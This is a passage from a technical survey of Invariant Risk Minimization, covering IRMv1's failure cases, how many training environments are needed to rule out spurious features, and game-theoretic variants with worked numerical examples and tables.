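Tuning $\lambda$ does not solve the problem either. The intended predictor and the bad one both have zero penalty, and the bad one has lower risk, so its IRMv1 objective is lower for every $\lambda$. Kamath and colleagues also track the IRMv1 solution as $\lambda$ grows, and it moves from the ERM solution towards the solution under the scalar constraint. In this example, the loss at $\beta = 0.9$ rises from 0.304 with no penalty to about 0.33 at $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and 0.37 at $\lambda = 10{,}000$. Such large weights are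 necessary because ERM already nearly satisfies the scalar constraint. At the ERM solution, the derivative that IRMv1 squares is about 0.0013 in one environment and $-0.0013$ in the other.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe the same obstacle in terms of multi-objective optimisation, where one solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Their example uses $\alpha = 0.1$ with $\beta = 0.11$ and $0.4$. The bad predictor dominates the intended one in both average training loss and IRMv1 penalty, so no trade-off between those two objectives can lead to the intended predictor. They add the V-REx penalty, which is the variance of the risk across environments, as a third objective and prove that this restores agreement with full IRM in the two-bit family.

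### When the failure occurs

The failure occurs over a limited range of parameter values. The extra solutions exist only if the stable bit has $\alpha$ below 0.146. IRMv1 selects the bad one only if it also has lower training risk than the intended predictor, which happens when the average $B$ exceeds $A\sqrt{2A^2 - 1}$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, that means an average $\beta$ below about 0.288. If colour is less reliable than this in training, the risk term selects the intended predictor.

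The scalar constraint does worse than ERM in only some of the cases where it fails to recover the invariant predictor. The bad predictor's weights depend only on $\alpha$, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ they are exactly the least-squares weights for an environment with $\beta \approx 0.169$. ERM puts more weight on colour than the bad predictor does if colour is more reliable in the training data than in that environment, and less if it is less reliable. At $\beta = 0.9$, the scalar constraint therefore gives a higher loss than ERM when the average training $\beta$ is between 0.169 and 0.288. Below 0.169 it gives a lower loss than ERM but still fails to recover the invariant predictor. With an average of 0.1, for instance, the loss would be 0.586 for ERM and 0.382 for the scalar constraint.

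Huh and Baidya find the same structure in a regression problem where the label is an angle. One input copies the angle with probability 0.75 in every environment and is otherwise random, while another copies it with a probability that varies between environments. The scalar constraint again has four solutions, given by the formulas above with 0.75 in place of $A$, and one of the non-invariant solutions has a lower training loss than the intended one. They ran gradient descent on the penalised objective with a penalty weight of 50,000, and from most starting points it did not converge to the intended predictor.

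The problem also arises with logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, which Kamath and colleagues analyse as well as squared error. With logistic loss, Huh and Baidya find only invariant local optima in the two-bit version of Colored MNIST with 25% label noise, but they also find non-invariant ones when the noise is lowered to 10%, with $\beta = 0$ and $0.2$.

Several successors of IRMv1 start from the same relaxation. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) lists IB-IRM, which adds an information bottleneck, PAIR, which adds multi-objective optimisation, and BIRM, which adds Bayesian inference. All three keep the scalar head fixed at 1, so any protection against this failure has to come from what they add to the gradient condition.

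Accuracy would not reveal the problem in the main example. All three predictors put more weight on $X_1$ than on $X_2$, so the sign of their output always follows the stable bit, and each is right 90% of the time in every environment. They differ only in how confident they are. The bad predictor is therefore as good as the others for yes-or-no answers, but it may be much worse for a user who acts on the probabilities.

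Huh and Baidya report a similar pattern on images. They trained IRMv1 on a version of Colored MNIST with less label noise, using an augmented Lagrangian method, which adjusts a multiplier for each constraint during training so that a moderate penalty weight is enough. Between training and the test environment, accuracy fell only from 93% to 91%, but cross-entropy rose from 0.17 to 0.47. ERM did worse on both measures in the test environment, at 80% and 0.73, so relying on colour did not make IRMv1 worse than ordinary training here. IRMv1's accuracies are higher than the stated 10% label noise should allow, so the real noise was probably lower. The experiment is therefore a poor test of the exact formulas, but the gap between training and test loss is still clear.

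### What a richer head would repair

In the two-bit example, a small extension of the head rules out the bad predictor. The extended head computes $w_1 f + w_3 f^3$, and changing either coefficient from $w_1 = 1$ and $w_3 = 0$ must not lower the risk. This adds the condition $\mathbb{E}[f^3(f - Y)] = 0$. The bad predictor fails this condition because the left-hand side is 0.006 in one training environment and 0.015 in the other.

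The cubic term works because the two outputs have different sizes, so errors in the "agree" and "differ" groups that cancelled when weighted by $f$ cannot also cancel when weighted by $f^3$. Together, the two conditions force each output to equal the average label in its group, which is the full IRM constraint. Adding a constant to the head would not have helped, because $f$ and $Y$ both average zero in every environment.

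The cubic head also avoids the saddle-point problem that Arjovsky raised for nonlinear heads. Although $w_1 f + w_3 f^3$ is nonlinear in $f$, it is linear in the coefficients, so the risk is convex in them. A neural-network head would not have this property.

It is less clear how far such repairs extend. Huh and Baidya consider heads built from any fixed collection of functions of $f$ and find the same weakness, since each condition compares an average involving the label with another average that depends on the environment. They conclude that no restricted class of heads gives a meaningful form of invariance. That seems too strong for the two-bit case, where two functions are enough because the outputs have only two sizes. But a neural network can output a continuous range of values, and any fixed finite set of functions then leaves some differences undetected. Each extra function narrows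 the gap between the relaxed constraint and full IRM but adds another average to estimate from data.

### An invariant predictor can be the wrong one

Kamath and colleagues show that solving the full IRM problem exactly can capture the right invariances and still give a sub-optimal predictor, because an invariant predictor's loss may vary between environments. The solution is the invariant predictor with the lowest training risk, but a different one may perform better in other environments.

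A variation on the cows and camels example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the two species are equally common and that some animals wear an ear tag that always identifies their species. In the first country 80% of the animals are tagged, and in the second 60%. The tag is invariant because, in both countries, a tagged animal is always the species on its tag and an untagged one is equally likely to be either. The animal's shape, as captured by the camera, is also invariant, and it gives the right answer for 75% of the pictures in each country.

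A rule that combines tag and shape may not be invariant. Suppose shape is right for 75% of untagged animals in the first country but only 60% in the second, with its accuracy on tagged animals set so that it is right for 75% of all animals in each country. No single rule for untagged animals is then best in both countries, so IRM has to choose between tag and shape. With half the squared error as the loss, the tag rule has a loss of 0.1 in the first country and 0.2 in the second, while the shape rule has 0.375 in both, so IRM chooses the tag. In a third country where nobody tags animals, the tag rule always outputs zero and has a loss of 0.5, while the shape rule still has 0.375.

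A better relaxation would not prevent this failure of identification, because both predictors satisfy the full constraint in all three countries. Only their losses show that one of them depends on a condition that may change. The two-bit family does not have this problem, because the intended predictor has the same loss for every $\beta$.

### Exact invariance in finite samples

The calculations so far use true probabilities, but a learner has only samples, and Kamath and colleagues describe IRM as extremely fragile to sampling. In the two-bit example with $\alpha = 0.1$, the stable bit might be wrong for 10.0% of the sampled examples in the first environment and 10.5% in the second. With 10,000 examples from each, a gap at least that large occurs about a quarter of the time. The best head on $X_1$ then multiplies it by 0.80 in one sample and 0.79 in the other, so the intended representation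 violates the exact IRM constraint.

The scalar constraint does no better. With all the other probabilities at their true values, the small gap removes every solution near the intended predictor. Apart from the zero predictor, only $0.50X_1 - 0.33X_2$ is left, which gives colour a negative weight. If we exchange the two error rates, the remaining solution is $0.57X_1 + 0.38X_2$, which relies on colour even more than the bad predictor from the true distribution. The two training environments differ so little in $\beta$ that a tiny error in estimating the stable relation looks like a large effect of colour.

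Some tolerance is therefore necessary, and Kamath and colleagues also consider a version of IRM that allows violations up to $\varepsilon$. This tolerance must be larger than the sampling noise, or the constraint will reject invariant features, but smaller than the variation due to spurious features. In the example, the average label when the bits differ changes by 0.115 between the training environments. With 100 examples per environment, the standard error of the corresponding comparison for the stable bit alone is about 0.12, so no tolerance reliably separates the two features. With 10,000 examples, the standard error falls to 0.012, and a suitable $\varepsilon$ exists.

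A small violation of invariance in the training environments also doesn't bound the violation in other environments. When both bits are 1, the average label falls only from 0.946 to 0.929 between the training environments, but it is zero at $\beta = 0.9$.

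## How many environments are needed to rule out spurious features

A better solver or a richer head cannot rule out a spurious feature that is invariant across all the training environments. In theory, the number of environments needed to prevent this ranges from two to more than the number of inputs, depending on the assumptions about the data. Most of the results below assume unlimited data from each environment and an exact solver, so they address only whether the invariant predictor can be identified.

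### The count in the original paper

Arjovsky and colleagues give a sufficient number of environments for linear models in their Theorem 9. The label is $Y = \gamma^\top Z_1 + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1$. The learner sees $d$ inputs $X$, which are a linear mixture of $Z_1$ and other variables $Z_2$. The variables $Z_2$ may correlate with $Z_1$ and the noise in any way. Some linear map recovers $Z_1$ from $X$, so the intended predictor, which computes $\gamma^\top Z_1$, can be written as a coefficient vector $v^*$ applied to $X$.

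For any other predictor $v^* + x$, half the gradient of the risk in environment $e$ is

$$q_e(x) = \mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}]\,x - \mathbb{E}[X^e \varepsilon^e].$$

Let $v^*$ be the intended predictor. A head on the representation $\Phi$ can produce $v^* + x$ and be optimal in every training environment only if $\Phi$ discards the gradient of each environment's risk at $v^* + x$. A representation of rank $r$ discards only $d - r$ dimensions, so no such head exists if the gradients span more than that. The training environments are in linear general position of degree $r$ if the gradients span more than $d - r$ dimensions for every non-zero $x$, and if there are more than $d - r + d/r$ environments. Any invariant predictor on a representation of rank $r$ must then be the intended one, and it is invariant across all environments, including those not used in training.

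The synthetic experiment in the same paper had ten causes and ten effects of the label, so $d = 20$. The theorem then requires the following numbers of environments.

| Rank of $\Phi$ | $d - r + d/r$ | Environments required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 40 |
| 5 | 19 | 20 |
| 10 | 12 | 13 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 |

A representation that keeps exactly the ten causes has rank 10 and needs 13 environments. The experiment used three, and IRMv1 still did well. Two environments are enough at full rank, because a representation that keeps every input is invariant only if all environments have the same least-squares solution, which rarely happens by chance.

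Theorem 10 of the paper shows that the covariance matrices that violate general position have measure zero, so matrices drawn at random from a continuous distribution would satisfy it. Environments that differ in only one setting are not drawn this way. In the linear example with inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$, the gradient at the zero predictor points along $(s, 2s)$, which is the same direction for every noise level $s$. Adding noise levels therefore never produces general position of degree 1. IRM still recovers the intended predictor in this example, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

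How the data is split into environments also matters. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that two random halves of a dataset have the same distribution and so provide no diversity. Splitting by an arbitrary variable can provide diversity, but it may also create new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance that the algorithm is meant to find.

They had hoped to show that each environment also removes one degree of freedom from the set of solutions for nonlinear models, but they could not formulate a nonlinear version of general position and prove that it almost always holds. They also call their count for linear models pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments, and suggest that richer heads might rule out more false solutions with fewer environments.

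### A Gaussian model with a threshold

A sufficient number leaves open what happens below it. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, answer this for a classification problem with $d_c$ invariant features $z_c$ and $d_s$ spurious features $z_e$. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, with the same class proportions everywhere, and

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c,\, \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e,\, \sigma_e^2 I), \qquad x = f(z_c, z_e).$$

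The mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ are constant across environments, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ vary. The learner sees only $x$, but $f$ is injective, so the features can in principle be recovered from $x$. With equal class sizes, the intended predictor has log-odds $2\mu_c^\top z_c/\sigma_c^2$.

Suppose that $f$ is linear, and let $E$ be the number of training environments. If $E > d_s$, then under mild conditions every linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint with a non-zero head ignores the spurious features. If $E \le d_s$ and the spurious means are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features and has lower risk than the intended predictor, so exact minimisation does not return the intended predictor.

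The construction below the threshold looks for a direction $p$ of length 1 with

$$p^\top \mu_e = \sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu \quad \text{in every training environment},$$

where $\tilde\mu$ is the same number throughout. The best coefficient on a Gaussian feature is twice its mean divided by its variance. For the feature $p^\top z_e$ this is $2\sigma_e^2\tilde\mu/\sigma_e^2 = 2\tilde\mu$, which no longer depends on the environment. Finding $p$ means solving $E$ linear equations in $d_s$ unknowns, which is possible when $E \le d_s$ and the means are independent.

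For example, suppose there are two environments, A and B, a single feature $z_c$ with mean $y$ and variance 1, and two spurious features. The first spurious feature is informative only in A, and the second only in B. The direction $p = (0.447, 0.894)$ combines the two spurious features.

| | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious means $\mu_e$ | (2, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Spurious variance $\sigma_e^2$ | 1 | 4 |
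| Mean of $p^\top z_e$ when $y = 1$ | 0.894 | 3.578 |
| Best coefficient on $p^\top z_e$ | 1.789 | 1.789 |
| Error of the intended predictor | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Error with $p^\top z_e$ added | 9.0% | 2.0% |
| Same predictor, spurious means reversed | 44% | 86% |

Neither spurious feature is invariant on its own, but their combination exactly satisfies both the scalar constraint and the full IRM constraint. The bad predictor in the two-bit example satisfies only the scalar one. A better relaxation would therefore not rule out the combination.

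Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that a predictor with no invariant features can outperform the intended one. With equal class sizes, this happens in every environment where $\sigma_e\tilde\mu$ exceeds $\|\mu_c\|/\sigma_c$. In the table, environment B meets this condition ($p^\top z_e$ alone has an error of 3.7%), but environment A does not (18.6%). In their simulations with random means and unit variances, the spurious predictor outperformed the intended one until there were roughly $d_s - d_c$ environments, which would be about 90 with 10 invariant and 100 spurious features.

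Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the threshold with three invariant and six spurious features. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy, and the spurious ones 99.8% as long as their relation to the label held. With up to six environments, IRM mostly matched ERM and failed badly when that relation reversed; with more than six, it did much better. With exactly six, it occasionally found the invariant solution. They suspect that the misleading solution is then a single point, which the optimiser may miss. Training was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution, so they had to tune the penalty weight and learning rate carefully.

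### One environment more than the threshold

The upper half of the result needs a small correction, because one of its conditions, on the spurious variances, cannot hold with exactly $d_s + 1$ environments whose means span the spurious space. The condition requires two different values of a ratio computed from the coefficients that express one mean in terms of the others. With $d_s + 1$ environments, the means satisfy only one linear relation, up to scale, so the ratio is the same whichever mean is chosen.

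The gap matters in a case with one spurious feature and two environments. Suppose $z_c$ again has mean $y$ and variance 1, while the spurious feature $z_e$ has mean $2y$ and variance 4 in the first environment, and mean $y$ and variance 1 in the second. The single feature $3.56z_c + z_e$ satisfies the IRM constraint because its best coefficient is 2/3 in both environments. Its error is 8.7% in the first environment and 10.9% in the second, compared with 15.9% for the intended predictor. If the mean of $z_e$ in the first environment changed to $-2y$, the error there would rise to 35%.

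Mixing the two kinds of feature gives the false solution one more degree of freedom than $p$ had. A third environment rules out this solution unless its spurious mean and variance lie on the straight line through the first two pairs of values. For general $d_s$, the proof uses $d_s + 2$ environments and assumes that their parameters satisfy no special relation. When all the variances are equal, $d_s + 1$ environments are enough to force the representation to ignore the spurious features, provided their means satisfy no such relation. In both cases, the number of environments grows linearly with $d_s$.

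Rosenfeld and colleagues' result still requires fewer environments than Theorem 9. If the input has as many dimensions as there are features and $\Phi$ keeps only the invariant features, Theorem 9 requires more than $d_s + 1 + d_s/d_c$ environments. It requires many more when a few features generate a large image, because the number required grows with the number of pixels. Rosenfeld and colleagues also object that the theorem does not establish the rank of the solution to the IRM problem.

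### Algorithms that need fewer environments

The linear threshold belongs to IRM and not to the Gaussian data. IRM asks only whether the best head stays the same, while the model also fixes the distribution of the invariant features within each class. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, use this directly. Write the linear mixture as $x = Az_c + Bz_e$. The average input of the positive class in environment $e$ is then

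$$\bar x_e = A\mu_c + B\mu_e.$$

The first term is constant, so these averages differ only in spurious directions. The first algorithm, ISR-Mean, applies principal component analysis (which finds the directions of greatest variation) to the class averages. It keeps the $d_c$ directions in which the averages do not vary and fits an ordinary classifier using only those directions.

ISR-Mean needs $d_s + 1$ environments, which is not much of an improvement on the number IRM needs. But it requires no condition on the variances, and it solves the two-environment case above, where the class averages differ only in the spurious direction. Both of its optimisation steps have efficient solvers that reach the global minimum, whereas the IRM problem is non-convex.

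Their second algorithm, ISR-Cov, uses covariances and needs only two environments with different spurious variances. The covariance of $x$ within a class is $\sigma_c^2 AA^\top + \sigma_e^2 BB^\top$. Subtracting one environment's covariance from another's removes the first term and leaves a multiple of $BB^\top$, which reveals every spurious direction. For problems with $k$ classes, *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang and Balasubramaniam, 2023) reduces the number of environments needed by the method based on averages to about $d_s/k + 1$, because each class contributes its own averages. With 100 spurious features and ten classes, that is 11 environments instead of 101. The paper's regression version still needs $d_s + 1$.

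*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) allows more complicated spurious covariances. Each is the sum of an arbitrary matrix and a random matrix drawn independently for each environment. The algorithm divides the environments into groups. In each round, it takes a new group and finds the largest set of feature directions whose covariance within each class is the same in every environment in the group. It keeps only those directions for the next round, and fits a classifier once the number of remaining directions equals the number of invariant features.

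Each round must use a new group of environments. A combination of spurious features may match by chance in the few environments of one group, but the random parts of the covariances make it unlikely to match again in the next. Each round removes a constant fraction of the dimensions, so about $\log d_s$ rounds are enough. For example, if each round halved the number of spurious directions, ten rounds would reduce 1,024 to one. The number of environments also grows only logarithmically with $d_s$, apart from lower-order factors, and the algorithm recovers the intended predictor with high probability.

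Chen and colleagues show that even with the richer covariances, IRM can still select a purely spurious predictor when $E \le d_s$. They also mention a simple algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments under the same assumptions, but reject it as too brittle and too closely tied to the model. These counts are therefore a poor guide to how many environments a real dataset needs, and they don't account for computing time, which can also be an obstacle.

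All these methods require a stronger kind of stability than IRM does, because the distribution of the invariant features within each class, or at least its averages or covariances, must be constant. Colored MNIST meets this condition, but only while the mix of digits stays the same. Wang and colleagues nevertheless report better worst-case accuracy on two image datasets and one text dataset when they apply their algorithms to features from trained networks.

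### A nonlinear predictor with almost no penalty

With a nonlinear mixture $f$ and no limit on the representation, counting environments breaks down. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves like the intended one near the training data and like ERM everywhere else. The simplest version has $\sigma_e = 1$ in every environment:

1. Around each spurious mean $\mu_e$, and around its opposite $-\mu_e$, draw a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_s}$, with $\epsilon$ slightly above 1.
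2. If the spurious features of an example fall inside any ball, the representation outputs the invariant features and sets the spurious ones to zero.
3. If they fall outside all the balls, the representation outputs both kinds of feature.
4. The head uses the ERM coefficients throughout.

In high dimensions, almost all samples from a Gaussian with unit variances lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d_s}$ from its mean, so the balls contain nearly all the training data. The share outside is at most

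$$p_\epsilon = \exp\left(-\tfrac{d_s}{8}\min\{\epsilon - 1,\, (\epsilon - 1)^2\}\right).$$

For $d_s = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 1.5$, a typical sample is 31.6 from its mean and the radius is 38.7. The formula gives the share of samples outside the balls, $p_\epsilon$, as about $3 \times 10^{-14}$. Inside the balls the spurious outputs are zero, so changing their coefficients does not affect the risk. Only the samples outside contribute to the gradient with respect to those coefficients. The penalty squares this gradient, so it is proportional to $p_\epsilon^2$, about $7 \times 10^{-28}$, times a factor that grows with $d_s$ and the size of the means.

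A new environment can fall outside the balls without being extreme. Suppose that every coordinate of every spurious mean is an independent draw with variance 1. The squared distance from a new environment's sample to an old mean is then about $3d_s$, with $2d_s$ from the difference between the means and $d_s$ from the sample's noise. With $d_s = 1{,}000$, the distance is about 55, well beyond the radius of 38.7, so the predictor uses the ERM rule on nearly every example. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that if the spurious relation reverses strongly enough, the error is close to 97.5% or higher. This part of the proof also assumes that the ERM coefficients work reasonably well in each training environment.

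They conclude that IRM has no real advantage over ERM in this setting unless the training environments nearly cover the space of possible ones, in which case ERM would also do well. The argument persuasively limits what a small penalty can guarantee, but the theorem only shows that such a predictor exists. A network would have to learn where each training environment lies and switch its behaviour at the edge, and the proof gives no reason to think that gradient descent would learn this. Any method that does not restrict the representation has the same difficulty, because the training data contain almost no examples on which the two predictors differ.

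### When an exact solution is optimal

The false predictor has a very small penalty but does not satisfy the exact constraint. Toyota and Fukumizu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study exact solutions and reach a positive result for nonlinear models. They divide the inputs into $X_1$ and $X_2$ and allow every environment in which the distribution of the label given $X_1$ stays the same, no matter how $X_2$ relates to $X_1$ and the label.

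For squared error, every exact solution of the bilevel problem minimises the OOD risk under four conditions:

1. Every continuous representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.
2. The training environments together cover all possible values of $X_1$.
3. The representation has at least as many dimensions as $X_1$.
4. The probability density of the label given $X_1$ is continuous.

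For cross-entropy, the fourth condition changes: at every value of $X_1$, at least two labels must be possible.

The proof first shows that predicting from $X_1$ alone is best in the worst case. For any environment there is another with the same distribution of $X_1$ and the label, but with $X_2$ unrelated to both, where using $X_2$ gains nothing. It then shows that an invariant representation cannot depend on $X_2$. Suppose it gives different outputs for two photographs of the same ambiguous animal, one on grass and one on sand. In one possible environment such animals stand on grass only if they are cows, and in another only if they are not. The output for the grass photograph would then mean "cow" in the first environment and "not a cow" in the second. The remaining problem is to predict the label from $X_1$, and the second condition ensures that the training risk determines the answer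 everywhere.

The first condition assumes the answer to the identification question. Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge that nobody has found sufficient conditions for it to hold in their general setting, so the theorem gives no number of environments. The condition fails in the earlier example with ear tags, where tag and shape both look invariant in training, although no single choice of $X_1$ makes both invariant across all the environments the theorem allows. Their definition of invariance is also stricter than the original, because it requires the whole distribution of the label given the features, not just its average, to stay the same. The theorem therefore does not cover the original linear example, in which the noise in the label varies.

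### Labels that the invariant features fully determine

The requirement that two labels be possible excludes a common case. If an animal's shape always determines its species, a predictor can make no errors in training and still use the background. Let $Z_1$ be $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel, and let $Z_2$ be $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand, agreeing with $Z_1$ for 90% of the pictures in one environment and 80% in the other. The sign of $Z_1 + 0.5Z_2$ is always correct, so no head can improve on this predictor in either environment. More environments with the same two values of $Z_2$ would not rule it out. But if $Z_2$ were $-4$ for a cow in a new environment, the sum would be $-1$ and the prediction would be wrong.

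*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) adds an information bottleneck constraint for this case. It limits how much information the representation carries, for instance by preferring low entropy, the average number of bits needed to record the representation's value. With equal numbers of cows and camels, $Z_1$ has an entropy of 1 bit. The sum takes four values instead of two, and its entropy is 1.47 bits in the first environment and 1.72 in the second. Among the linear representations that allow zero error, the bottleneck therefore selects one that uses only $Z_1$.

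Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues prove that combining a bottleneck of this kind with invariance fixes important failures when the invariant features contain all the information about the label, and preserves IRM's earlier successes when they do not. They also show that restrictions on how the environments may differ must be much stronger for linear classification than for linear regression. However, the bottleneck cannot distinguish shape from background if both are binary and both match the label perfectly in training.

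### The number of examples

With finite data, how IRM compares with ERM depends on what changes between environments. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2021) first considers covariate shift, where the distribution of the inputs changes but the relation of the label to all the inputs does not. In this case, both methods approach the same solution as the data grow, and neither has a clear advantage with a limited sample.

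The result is different when the inputs include effects of the label, or when hidden variables influence both the inputs and the label. The original linear example is of this kind. Under the conditions of the analysis, ERM then remains biased however much data it has, while IRM comes close to the OOD solution with a finite sample. But more examples cannot make up for missing environments. In the case with two spurious features and two environments, an exact IRM solver would still return a predictor that relies on both spurious features, even with unlimited data.

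## Invariant prediction as a game between environments

IRMv1 replaces the IRM constraint with a weaker one. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) keeps the full constraint and changes how training searches for a solution. Each environment has its own head on a shared representation, and the model predicts with the average of all the heads. In classification, the model averages the heads' scores for each class before converting them to probabilities. Training adjusts each environment's head to lower the averaged predictor's risk in that environment, while the other heads stay fixed.

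### Why an equilibrium is an invariant predictor

Let $w^e$ be the head of environment $e$, let $n$ be the number of training environments, and let $\bar w$ be the average of the heads. For a given representation $\Phi$, the heads are in Nash equilibrium if no environment can lower its own risk by changing only its own head:

$$R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \le R^e\!\left(\tfrac{1}{n}\Big[v + \sum_{q \ne e} w^q\Big] \circ \Phi\right) \quad \text{for every permitted head } v \text{ and every environment } e.$$

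Ahuja and colleagues prove that the averaged predictors at equilibrium are exactly the invariant predictors, as long as sums and multiples of permitted heads are also permitted. Suppose some head $w'$ had a lower risk than $\bar w$ in environment $e$. Changing $w^e$ to $n w' - \sum_{q \ne e} w^q$ would make the average $w'$ and lower the risk in $e$, so the heads were not in equilibrium. At an equilibrium, $\bar w$ must therefore be optimal in every environment. Conversely, if the heads average to a head that is optimal in every environment, changing one of them turns the average into another permitted head, which cannot have a lower risk, so the heads are in equilibrium.

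The proof fails if the replacement head is not allowed. With two environments and a single coefficient, suppose the other head is 1.5 and the better average is $-0.5$. The replacement head is then $-2.5$, which a limit of 2 on the size of coefficients would rule out. Linear heads with no limit on their coefficients meet the condition. Neural networks of unlimited depth come close enough that the result holds up to an arbitrarily small difference in risk. Networks of fixed size do not meet the condition, because the sum of two generally needs a larger network. The paper's experiments used networks of fixed size with a penalty on large weights, so the theorem does not strictly cover them.

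Where the theorem applies, it concerns the full IRM constraint, so with sufficiently flexible heads an equilibrium excludes the bad predictor in the two-bit example. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* also describes the game as closer to the original problem than IRMv1, because the game's heads need not be linear. But the game does not help with identification, so an equilibrium can still rely on a spurious feature if there are too few environments to rule it out.

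### Best-response training

The theorem describes equilibria but not how to reach one. Ahuja and colleagues use best-response dynamics, in which the players take turns improving their own choices. They test a version called F-IRM, which keeps the representation fixed, and one called V-IRM, which also trains it.

1. Create one head per environment. In F-IRM, set $\Phi$ to the identity, so that each head is a complete network applied to the raw image. In V-IRM, create a network for $\Phi$ as well.
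2. In V-IRM only, take a gradient step on $\Phi$ to lower the total risk of the averaged predictor over all environments.
3. Draw a batch from the first environment, compute the loss of the averaged predictor, and take a gradient step on that environment's head only.
4. Do the same for each of the other environments, then recompute the average.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the stopping rule applies. In V-IRM, return to step 2 after a set number of rounds.

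The stopping rule is necessary because training does not settle. On Colored Fashion MNIST, which applies the colouring scheme of Colored MNIST to pictures of clothes and shoes, F-IRM's training accuracy eventually alternated between about 88% and 75%. The predictor relied heavily on colour when accuracy was high and hardly used it when accuracy was low.

Ahuja and colleagues attribute the cycle to changes in which images the predictor gets wrong. While the predictor relies on colour, most of its errors are on images with a misleading colour. These are more common in the environment where colour indicates the correct label 80% of the time, so that environment's head changes to reduce the reliance on colour. The predictor then makes errors on images where colour would have helped, and the head for the environment where colour is correct 90% of the time changes to increase the reliance again.

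Training runs for at least as many steps as there are batches in the training data, then stops as soon as training accuracy falls below a threshold, which the researchers chose from a plot of the accuracy. The rule is meant to stop training while accuracy is in its low state. It does not use test data, but it depends on the assumption that lower training accuracy means less reliance on the spurious feature. The model it returns comes from one point in a cycle, not from an equilibrium.

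F-IRM may have no equilibrium. The identity representation discards nothing, so an invariant predictor would have to be the best predictor from the whole image in every environment. In Colored MNIST, a red digit between 5 and 9 has label 1 with probability 0.96 in one training environment and 0.92 in the other, so no single head is optimal in both. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the identity allows the same invariant predictors as any smooth one-to-one representation, but a one-to-one representation cannot discard colour either. They also argue that F-IRM can recover the causal predictor, assuming that the label noise is independent of all the inputs. This assumption is false when some inputs are effects of the label.

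### Results on images

Ahuja and colleagues compared the game with ERM and IRMv1 on four datasets. Colored Desprites contains circles and squares, and Structured Noise Fashion MNIST uses the position of a small noise patch, instead of colour, as the spurious feature. All four use the same flip probabilities as Colored MNIST, so the best invariant accuracy is 75%. The table gives the mean accuracy (%) over ten runs, with the standard deviation for the test environment.

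| Dataset | ERM, test | IRMv1, test | F-IRM, training | F-IRM, test | V-IRM, training | V-IRM, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 10.5 ± 0.7 | 62.8 ± 9.6 | 63.4 | 59.9 ± 2.7 | 64.0 | 49.1 ± 3.4 |
| Colored Fashion MNIST | 22.5 ± 0.7 | 55.3 ± 12.4 | 62.3 | 69.3 ± 5.8 | 69.0 | 70.2 ± 1.5 |
| Colored Desprites | 10.0 ± 0.1 | 51.8 ± 6.0 | 53.4 | 48.6 ± 3.1 | 56.3 | 50.0 ± 0.2 |
| Structured Noise Fashion MNIST | 20.1 ± 8.1 | 63.9 ± 11.0 | 51.5 | 62.0 ± 2.0 | 47.7 | 61.5 ± 0.5 |

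The game clearly avoids ERM's failure, but its mean accuracy is higher than IRMv1's only on Colored Fashion MNIST. Its results vary much less between runs, which Ahuja and colleagues present as its main practical advantage. Part of this advantage may be due to how they trained IRMv1. The standard deviation of IRMv1's accuracy on Colored MNIST was 9.6 points in their experiment, which used batches of 256, but only 2.5 in the original experiment, which used all the training images at every step.

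Some of the results also look less like invariance than the test accuracy suggests. On Colored Desprites, all the invariant methods score about 50%, no better than guessing. On Structured Noise Fashion MNIST, the game's predictor is 10 to 14 points more accurate in the test environment than in training. A predictor that ignored the patch would be about equally accurate in both, so training probably stopped at a point where the model used the patch in reverse, which helps in this particular test environment.

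### Linear games without bounds

Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar (2020), in *Linear Regression Games*, acknowledge that best-response training was not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and look for a simpler game where they can prove convergence. The representation is the identity, the heads are vectors of coefficients, and the loss is squared error. The prediction uses the sum of the heads instead of the average, which changes only the scale of the heads.

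Without limits on the coefficients, this game has little advantage over ERM. At an equilibrium, the sum must equal the least-squares solution of every environment. An equilibrium therefore exists only if these solutions are the same, in which case ERM finds the same predictor. In a test with one cause and one effect of the label, where the intended coefficients were (1, 0), both the unbounded game and ERM ended at (0.34, 0.67).

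### What bounds on the coefficients change

Suppose now that every coefficient of every head must lie between $-b$ and $b$. The choices then form a closed, bounded and convex set, and the risks are convex, so a classical theorem guarantees that the game has an equilibrium.

Suppose a single spurious feature has a best coefficient of $-0.5$ in environment 1 and $1$ in environment 2, with $b = 2$. Both heads start at zero and take turns. On its turn, each head moves to the permitted value that brings the sum of the two heads closest to its own environment's best coefficient.

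| Turn | Head that moves | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
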